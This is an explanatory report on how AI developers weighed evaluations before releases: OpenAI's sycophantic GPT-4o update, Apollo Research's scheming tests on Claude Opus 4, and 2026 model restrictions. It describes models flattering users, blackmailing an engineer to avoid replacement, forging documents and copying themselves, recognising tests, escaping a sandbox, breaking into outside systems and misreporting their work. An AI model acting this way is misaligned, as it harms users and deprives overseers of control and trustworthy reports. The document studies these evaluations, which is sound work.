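GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

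During one stage of training, the model writes answers and the company scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

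In simplified form, the combined score might be

score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user feedback

where *w* is the weight on feedback. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If *w* is 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish its weights, but they show how a modest change can reverse what the model learns to prefer. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

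### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which staff run before any user sees the model, generally looked good. They covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process.

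The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The results suggested that these users liked the new version.

Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

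Later reporting suggests that the worry was more specific than OpenAI described. In November 2025 The New York Times reported, based on interviews with employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going, and had discussed sycophancy in a dedicated Slack channel. It also reported that users in the trial were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day, which gave the company a commercial reason to like the result. Employees may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and OpenAI had a reason to describe them as vague. In both accounts, people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour had doubts before the launch, and the decision-makers went ahead because of the measurements.

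OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

### The withdrawal and the new rules

OpenAI released the update over two days, Thursday, April 24, and Friday, April 25. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in general use for about four days.

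In early May, OpenAI announced several changes:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch, as safety problems already could.
- Staff would block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B tests looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an extra "alpha" phase.
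- Even small updates would come with an announcement and a list of known limitations.

The developer Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer one to a good report on a computer outage. The longer explanation was unusually frank about a decision that the company could have blamed entirely on faulty tests. The new rules are weak in that OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who settles a disagreement, so a manager who wants to launch can still decide that a particular doubt is not serious enough.

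### Why the favourable numbers prevailed

The testers were worried about how the model treated people, but the user trial measured whether people liked it. Users often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well in such a trial. The good result was therefore almost no evidence against the testers' concern, and may even have supported it slightly.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 out of 1,000 updates are seriously sycophantic, and that testers object to 60% of those and 20% of the other 800. They would object to 120 sycophantic updates and 160 sound ones, so an update they object to has about a 43% chance of being seriously sycophantic. Now suppose that, of the updates they object to, 90% of the sycophantic ones and 70% of the sound ones do well with users. That leaves 108 sycophantic updates and 112 sound ones. The favourable user trial has raised the chance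 of a serious problem from 43% to 49%, though people in a meeting would probably have found it reassuring.

The offline evaluations did not test for sycophancy, so good scores were little evidence of whether the model was sycophantic. A long list of passed tests can still make a decision-maker more confident, because a missing test is harder to notice than the tests on the list.

The doubters were also in a weak position in the discussion because they were reporting a feeling, which others could put down to fussiness, whereas a score seems impersonal. As at Thiokol in 1986, only the people urging caution had to justify not having a figure.

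### The case for launching anyway

Experienced testers can probably find something that feels wrong about almost any new model. If vague unease were enough to stop a launch, a company might never release anything, including updates that fix real problems. People also get used to changes in tone that they dislike at first.

Whether this argument works depends on how often testers object to updates that turn out fine. Suppose 10 of 200 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about eight of those but also about 95 of the 190 good ones. Blocking every update that worried them would stop 103 launches, about 92% of them harmless. On these figures, a sensible executive would not block a launch because of unease alone. OpenAI has not published the real figures, and people tend to forget false alarms.

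OpenAI could also reverse its decision, as NASA could not after launching *Challenger*, and it restored the old model in about a day. Being able to reverse a launch makes it easier to defend launching on uncertain evidence. But a few days of bad advice to hundreds of millions of people can do harm that a later correction doesn't repair. A newspaper report about users whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the episode, though it is hard to know how much of such harm this update caused.

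OpenAI had more than two options, which weakens the argument for launching. It could have asked the testers for examples of answers that bothered them, then spent a few days checking how often the old and new versions gave such answers. The Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, so the company had a standard to test against. If the check had found nothing, the short delay would have done little harm, because the update had no pressing deadline and OpenAI had considered the changes too minor to announce.

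## An outside evaluator's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, explicitly advised Anthropic in writing against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved partway through training. The testers who doubted OpenAI's GPT-4o update that April, at about the same time, could report little more than a feeling. Anthropic released a later version of Claude Opus 4 on May 22 and published Apollo's advice with it. Apollo did not test that version until after the release, so on release day only Anthropic's own tests showed how much of the problem remained.

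### What Apollo looked for

Apollo mainly studies scheming. The Apollo researcher Alexander Meinke explains in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* that a model schemes when it covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend and hides its real abilities and aims. A model that makes an honest mistake or openly refuses an order is not scheming.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models. It asked Apollo to assess whether an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 could sabotage and deceive, and whether it tended to do so.

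In a typical Apollo test, the model acts as an agent for an invented company and discovers that someone plans to replace it with a model that has a different goal. Apollo then checks whether the original model copies itself over its successor, tampers with data or lies when questioned. The instructions in the "strong goal nudge" version give the model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, and add that nothing else matters, while those in the "no nudge" version only state the goal. One task gives the model no goal and checks whether it deliberately does badly after learning that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities.

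The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes repeated its lies when questioned. But it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems.

Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes the most extreme run, in which the model worked for an invented farming company and tried to lock in an animal welfare policy. The model wrote a "legally binding" ten-year commitment with forged signatures from regulators and shareholders, and $5 billion in penalties for reversing it. It also drafted a press release, hid copies of itself and wrote scripts to keep restoring its files. Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in this toy setting, because the model set up part of it wrongly. The forged document was dated April 29, 2025, and Apollo gives its scenarios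 believable dates, so it probably ran this test about three weeks before the release.

Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, either to its own staff or to customers, because the model schemed and deceived so often when deception helped it reach its goal. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic replied that it had already seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, and called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning". It attributed most of the behaviour to the snapshot's readiness to follow harmful system prompts. For example, when a system prompt told an early snapshot to act as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets, it tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material.

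While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally omitted a dataset from the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. This was the only dataset in that stage containing harmful system prompts. Anthropic restored the data but did not think the omission was the only cause, and it had to make several other changes. In one test, system prompts contained instructions to mislead an app's users, for instance by selling them fake medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

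Anthropic also questioned how realistic Apollo's tests were. Most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", none gave it the instructions an ordinary assistant would get, and the companies had names like "SocialMedia Co." These flaws are a good reason not to treat Apollo's rates as forecasts of how often customers would encounter deception. They explain less well why the snapshot schemed so much more than earlier models.

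Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied instead on similar scenarios in its own automated audit, in which an AI model tries many ways of provoking bad behaviour. On this evidence, it believed that the final version behaved "roughly in line with other deployed models". In a later risk report, Anthropic (2025) disclosed that Apollo had not shared the full details of its evaluations. Keeping tests private stops a developer from training a model to pass them, but also makes them hard for the developer to repeat. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again for the final version, but considered companies that neither admitted such risks nor guarded against them far worse.

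### The release

In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4 could avoid replacement only by blackmailing an engineer about an affair, and it did so in 84% of runs, even when the emails it was given stated that the replacement shared its values. But Anthropic found no sign of consistent hidden goals, and the model nearly always described its harmful actions openly. The company judged that the model's overall tendency to misbehave was comparable to that of earlier models and that the concerns did not amount to a major new risk.

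Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It adopted them because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rather than in response to Apollo's advice. The new measures focused on biological weapons.

Before a release, Anthropic's policy required tests covering such weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous abilities. A high rate of scheming did not trigger any particular safeguard or delay, so Anthropic's executives could decide how much weight to give Apollo's warning.

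Anthropic printed the advice in full. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing safety reports late or not at all. Without this disclosure, it would probably have looked as if no outsider had objected to Claude Opus 4.

### What Apollo found after the release

Apollo then tested the released version, apparently within days, since one of its scenarios is set in late May. It published the comparison on June 19, with Anthropic's permission. It pooled the runs from seven tasks to compare overall rates.

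| Instructions | Overall change from the snapshot | Individual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong goal nudge | No significant change | Four improved, three got worse |
| No nudge or no goal | Scheming roughly halved | Five improved, one got worse |

The further training had therefore helped, but without a nudge the released model still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Anthropic was too optimistic in believing that the model was back in line with others, at least when compared with Anthropic's own models.

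These results also don't fit well with Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot schemed mainly because it obeyed system prompts too readily, correcting this should have helped most where the prompts pushed hardest. Instead, the clear improvement came in the tests where the prompts didn't push the model. Anthropic could answer that it had trained the model to resist harmful instructions, and that an order to put renewable energy above everything else does not look harmful. But people can also overlook less obvious faults once a conspicuous one gives them a good explanation.

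Apollo was no longer sure its advice had been right. It had worried because the snapshot schemed on almost every test even without a nudge, and because its plans looked more determined than those of earlier models. But Apollo had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards it would add. The tests also did not separate a model's ability to scheme from its willingness to, so a higher score could reflect either.

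Apollo now described its advice as a "soft recommendation" against deploying the snapshot before more investigation and safety training. It also suggested better wording that warned that everyday users were likely to encounter some deception and urged Anthropic to find out where the behaviour came from. Apollo depends on companies for access, so it had a reason to soften a verdict that embarrassed Anthropic. But it gave sensible reasons for its doubts, and the same post included the unwelcome comparison with the Sonnet models.

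### Whether the advice changed anything

The most favourable reading is that the advice worked. Apollo told Anthropic not to deploy a version of the model, Anthropic trained it further, and customers received a version that schemed less. Anthropic gave this reading some support in a later risk report, where it acknowledged that early alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) influenced how much harmlessness training the model received and how far it dealt with system prompts.

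Anthropic might have done the same without Apollo's advice. It called the tested version an early snapshot and listed its final release candidates separately, so it may never have considered releasing the one Apollo advised against deploying. Its own staff had seen the same behaviour. The risk report does not separate Apollo's influence on training from that of Anthropic's own tests, which were far more extensive.

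Anthropic's internal records could show which reading is closer to the truth. If staff found the missing dataset and scheduled more training before Apollo's report arrived, the report probably changed little. If the report led them to start looking or to postpone the release, it mattered a good deal. It would also help to know whether anyone had proposed releasing that snapshot or one close to it. Anthropic did much of what Apollo's improved wording recommends, but Apollo wrote that wording after the release, so it doesn't help settle the question.

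The advice against internal deployment is harder still to assess. Anthropic reviewed how people used the model in internal and external trials before the release, but it did not report whether its staff had used the snapshot that Apollo tested. With its next major model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company gave staff several early snapshots to use provisionally. If it did the same with Claude Opus 4, employees may have been using that snapshot, or a similar one, before Apollo objected. Usage logs would show whether anyone withdrew it afterwards.

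Testing an early version gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, but each fix makes the results less informative about the model that customers get. For dangerous abilities, Anthropic dealt with this by counting the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is sensible for knowledge of weapons, since a later version may still have an ability that it doesn't show. It would make less sense for scheming, because developers train the model further to change how it behaves. The only good check is to run the same tests again on the final version before release.

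### When models recognise the test

Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, again using an early snapshot. This time it found very little deception, with a rate of 0% compared with up to 12% for other models, depending on the task. However, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that Apollo could not rule out that the low rates were partly due to the snapshot's awareness of being tested. The snapshot unambiguously referred to being tested in its written reasoning 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1, and in at least some cases it was more honest when it did so.

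Suppose two models each deceive in 10% of the runs they take for real and never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 22% of the tests and the second 58%, Apollo will measure deception rates of 7.8% (0.78 × 10%) and 4.2%. The second model will look almost twice as honest, though both would deceive real users equally often. On these invented figures, awareness alone could not bring the measured rate down to zero, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 may well have improved too. But a model may recognise more tests than its written output shows.

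Models' awareness of being tested had seemed a minor problem a few months earlier. In June 2025 Apollo reported that models had said they were being tested, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of cases, though it had checked only superficially. Apollo had already needed to fix its scenarios. For example, models had noticed that the file supposedly holding a model's successor was far too small to contain a real AI system.

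By early 2026, models' awareness of being evaluated had apparently become too serious a problem for Apollo Research to reach a verdict. Its web page *Scheming research*, which lists its contributions to system cards, has this entry for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February: "We declined to provide any formal assessment." According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical essay on the model's system card, Apollo could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of being evaluated. The essay criticizes Anthropic for treating this as a footnote rather than an alarm.

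Anthropic had other evidence, which outsiders could not have gathered without access to the model's internal workings. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments in which staff inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated, to see how it behaved without them. The company concluded that the model misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor, and released it.

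The critic is right that a missing verdict shouldn't reassure anyone. If a company treats "no assessment" as no objection, a model that is better at spotting tests will face fewer objections, whether or not it behaves better. A stricter company could instead wait for better tests. That would put the burden of proof back on those who want to release the model, but it could also hold up a safe model until testers had a suitable method.

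Apollo examined two more Claude models after giving its advice in 2025. Still, by August 2026 its list had only three entries for Anthropic, compared with 12 for OpenAI, and none for a Claude model after Opus 4.6. The list does not include reasons. A company may stop using an evaluator because of an unwelcome verdict, but also because of cost, timing or doubts about its methods.

In its work for OpenAI, Apollo moved to testing versions closer to the ones customers would use. It tested near-final snapshots of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5, it tested earlier checkpoints as well as what it called a "representative final checkpoint". In July 2026 it argued that outside assessments of whole training runs should become standard.

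## AI models restricted, delayed or cancelled after testing in 2026

After Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic trained the model further and released it in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and withheld some models, or some of their functions, from the public because of test results. The US government also forced two Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks. Both companies described their own decisions as costly restraint. But most of the findings came from their own staff, and several decisions followed a summer in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers.

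| Model | Finding | Who decided | Held back | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic: it found thousands of unknown software flaws | Anthropic | General access to models of its class, February to June | Access for about 50 partners, later about 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon researchers, reportedly: a way past Fable 5's safeguards | US Commerce Department | Both models, Fable 5 for 19 days | Older Claude models |
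| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI: hacking ability at its Critical level | OpenAI | The strongest cyber functions, for most users | The rest of the model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI: it exceeded its instructions and reported its work poorly | OpenAI | The whole model | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic's next model | None, since training had not begun | Anthropic | The first stage of training, for at least six weeks | Existing models and updates |
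| Other new Anthropic models | Anthropic: its misuse filters were not good enough | Anthropic | General release, until the filters improve | Existing models and updates |

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too powerful for public release. In internal tests it had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some of which had survived decades of human review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. An early version also escaped a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment for testing. It reached the internet without permission and emailed the supervising researcher to report its success. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, and later to about 150 more organisations.

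On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had similar abilities but included safeguards that blocked high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. A few trusted organisations received Claude Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic in October that the company first had models of this class in February but waited until June because it needed stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

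The finding probably delayed general release by four months at most. Any company needs some time between finishing a model and selling it, and outsiders can only guess when Anthropic would have released this one if it had been worse at hacking. Still, the restriction closely matched what the tests found. The model was good at hacking, so Anthropic gave early access to people working on cyber defence and added new cyber safeguards for general release. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had less reason to match the restriction to the finding so closely.

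The restriction did not fully limit access to defenders. The software blog Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, and the Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, was using it for cyberattacks. The defenders' advantage was also temporary. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That gave defenders about six months from the April announcement to fix what flaws they could.

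### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic argued that it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported.

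The government had apparently learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that Amazon researchers found it, while The Next Web points to a technique that someone published on X on June 10. The first account has better support, because Anthropic later announced a fix for the technique in "the Amazon report", according to The Free Press Journal. Amazon had conflicting interests, since it had invested billions in Anthropic but was also developing competing models.

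Security experts could not easily judge the order because the letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without one. Fortune reported that dozens of security executives agreed in an open letter that finding such flaws was a normal ability for any model built to write secure code.

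The Center for AI Safety thought the government had a reasonable argument. Anthropic had considered Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly, and a jailbreak that removed Fable 5's safeguards would give the public similar capabilities. The argument depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic maintained that it exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some access to Mythos 5 had resumed the week before, according to Baran (2026). Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. It added that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined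 the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the suspension gained the public little beyond a fix for that one technique.

The finding very probably changed what happened to Fable 5. Anthropic was selling the model and wanted to continue, but the government stopped it within days, and access returned after Anthropic had a fix for that technique. Officials may have had other reasons for acting so drastically. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

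Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. The week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Officials were already worried about such models when the warning reached them, so they may have needed little persuading.

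### GPT-6 Astra and the British tests

In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities had reached Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at this level in cybersecurity, and it began the release two days later.

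OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The finding changed the product most customers received more than it delayed the release, which began less than a month after OpenAI's first warning. A short wait isn't necessarily careless if the safeguards are ready, but OpenAI itself measured the danger, built the safeguards and decided they were enough.

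On September 28, 25 days after the release began, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its findings on Astra. The Next Web described them in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The institute tested a pre-release version entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

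These rates do not measure how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because customers use it with the classifiers and most of their tasks are very different from the test. But even if the classifiers stopped 95% of such attacks, about 1.5% of runs in the same situation would still result in an attack. The comparison between the models is more informative. Under the same conditions, the newer model overstepped its task more than four times as often as the older one.

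The institute had also found that the model could attack outsiders while working for an honest customer. OpenAI's restriction on who could use the strongest cyber functions dealt mainly with malicious customers and did less to address this danger. The trusted testers with access to the full functions were probably working in conditions closest to those in which the institute had seen the attacks.

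The report was published too late to change the release. The institute had tested an earlier version, so OpenAI may have known the results sooner, and they could have influenced its safeguards. On the day the findings came out, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back Astra's successor because of a similar fault. It attributed the decision to its own standards and did not mention the British tests.

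### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model did not reliably stay within the scope and authorisation of its tasks, and OpenAI was dissatisfied with how it reported its work to users. A user who gets a misleading report may never learn that the model did more than it was authorised to do.

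Jain described a trade-off between these faults and laziness. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that keeps trying may get round the obstacle in a way nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the company was sacrificing a real improvement.

Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont called it a delay and attributed the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers, while CBS News reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi later anticipated a GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI meant to skip this version and fix its faults in the next.

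In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts because the measurements were good. This time the model again had an attractive improvement, but OpenAI gave more weight to the safety concerns, in line with the launch rules it had announced after the GPT-4o update. The concerns were also more specific than a feeling and easier to defend in a meeting.

Of the decisions companies made for themselves in 2026, this decision by OpenAI is the best candidate for instrumental use of an evaluation. OpenAI had planned a release and had a commercial reason to go ahead, but it stopped after a finding about that particular model. But it had also just received a lot of bad publicity about the same fault.

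### Anthropic's two delays in November

On November 30 Amodei announced several delays at once, including a six-week delay to a model that did not yet exist. Johnson (2026) merged the delays in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reporting that Anthropic was holding back its latest model from the public for six weeks while it improved the safeguards. A reader would have pictured a finished model waiting for approval.

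Anthropic had moved the start of that model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to make the model behave more reliably. He promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

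Anthropic had paused the general release of some finished models. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and he set no date for the releases. He also disclosed that the company had limited its staff's use of one advanced model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Tests played a different part in each decision. Anthropic paused releases because it had examined its classifiers and judged them inadequate. It delayed training its next model because it had raised the standards it had to meet before training. That model did not yet exist, so no test of it could have caused the delay. The nearest thing to a report behind the delay was a search of Anthropic's internal systems, in which the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model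 to January*. Amodei said other companies were finding flaws on a similar scale.

Anthropic had probably told investors about the training delay five weeks earlier. Its share prospectus of October 26 disclosed that it had postponed pretraining a new "frontier" model for more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as describing the same delay. The prospectus passages it quotes do not give the months, so they could refer to an earlier delay, but the length and the main reason match. In November Amodei added the dates, the work on the model's behaviour and the promise to extend the delay if necessary.

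### What the delays cost

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. At that speed, losing six weeks would set the company back about as much as losing twelve would have the year before. The true loss is smaller, because the company can use the time to improve its methods and data.

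The prospectus is evidence that the delay was real and that Anthropic expected it to hurt the company. It warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress compared with rivals and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches is scathing about the announcement but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough.

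Outsiders can't distinguish a delay for safety from an ordinary one without knowing the original schedule. Companies often miss internal deadlines because equipment arrives late or an experiment fails, and a chief executive with several true reasons for a delay will naturally mention the most admirable one. Publishing the schedule in advance would solve this, but rivals would then know when to expect the next model. A company could instead show its plans to an outside evaluator, who could later confirm whether and why they had changed. The evaluator could also check Anthropic's new experiment of waiting 14 days before using an advanced model to help develop more capable ones.

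Critics also noticed that Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* describes the release as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

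These releases mean that Anthropic had given up little current revenue when Amodei described the cost of the delays. The delays may still have been real. A company can reasonably update models whose risks it understands while holding back more capable ones, and a late start to training affects products that customers would not have seen for months. It's hard to know whether an update such as Fable 5.2 is a small improvement or a new model under an old name, and the company also makes that judgement.

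Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem worried about the cost. The rise isn't good evidence that they welcomed the delay, though, because a major share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

Keeping a model from customers may also do little to slow the company, which can still use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. In an August risk report, Anthropic described a stronger model, called only "Model 2", that it had no plans to release externally. It admitted being less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had also restricted a model internally, which is more impressive than pausing releases because it limits the company's own use, though he gave no dates for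 the restriction.

Assessing Amodei's claims, Zvi concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. He concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, except by admitting outside evaluators. A six-week delay is consistent with that conclusion if the company thinks it can spare the time.

### The hacking incidents of the summer

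Public embarrassment is an alternative explanation for the companies' caution. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of break-ins by AI agents that became public between July and September, around the time of several of the companies' decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
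| July 30 | Anthropic announces that Claude broke into three organisations |
| August 5 | News emerges that Meta's Muse model broke into another company |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a pause in some training |
| August 31 | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training for several weeks |
| September 18 | Google reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May |
| Late September | OpenAI discloses that its agents accessed government websites, and pauses training of its most advanced models |
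| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 30 | Amodei announces Anthropic's delays |

The restriction of Mythos and the order against Fable 5 came before any of these announcements, so the summer's publicity cannot explain them. It could explain the training pauses in August, which came later. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models after the incidents it had disclosed in late July (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Axios observed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

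Anthropic's public statements that month did not reliably show what it was doing. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause that had lasted several weeks and so had probably begun before Axios published the claim.

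Incidents often cannot be separated from tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in one. Prompted by OpenAI's embarrassment, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,000 evaluation runs, found three break-ins of its own, and then paused, so a technical assessment led to a decision. According to the prospectus, four Anthropic models had reached outside systems because a testing partner had left internet access on by mistake. One of them, faced with an impossible task, found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. This was harder to dismiss than an evaluator's warning that it could happen would have been.

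Amodei may be right that no incident directly caused the November delay, but the events of the summer could still explain why Anthropic raised its standards, and why employees, politicians and investors would have expected it to. By then Anthropic was also asking for laws that would impose similar limits on every leading developer, so it had a reason to show that a company could operate under them.

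Incidents can also make a report more influential rather than replace it, because executives who have just seen a series of break-ins will want to be surer that a model is safe. An adverse report might then stop a release that it would not have stopped before the incidents. This may have affected the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites, its researchers found that the model also exceeded its instructions, and its executives had strong reason to be strict about safety.

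## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

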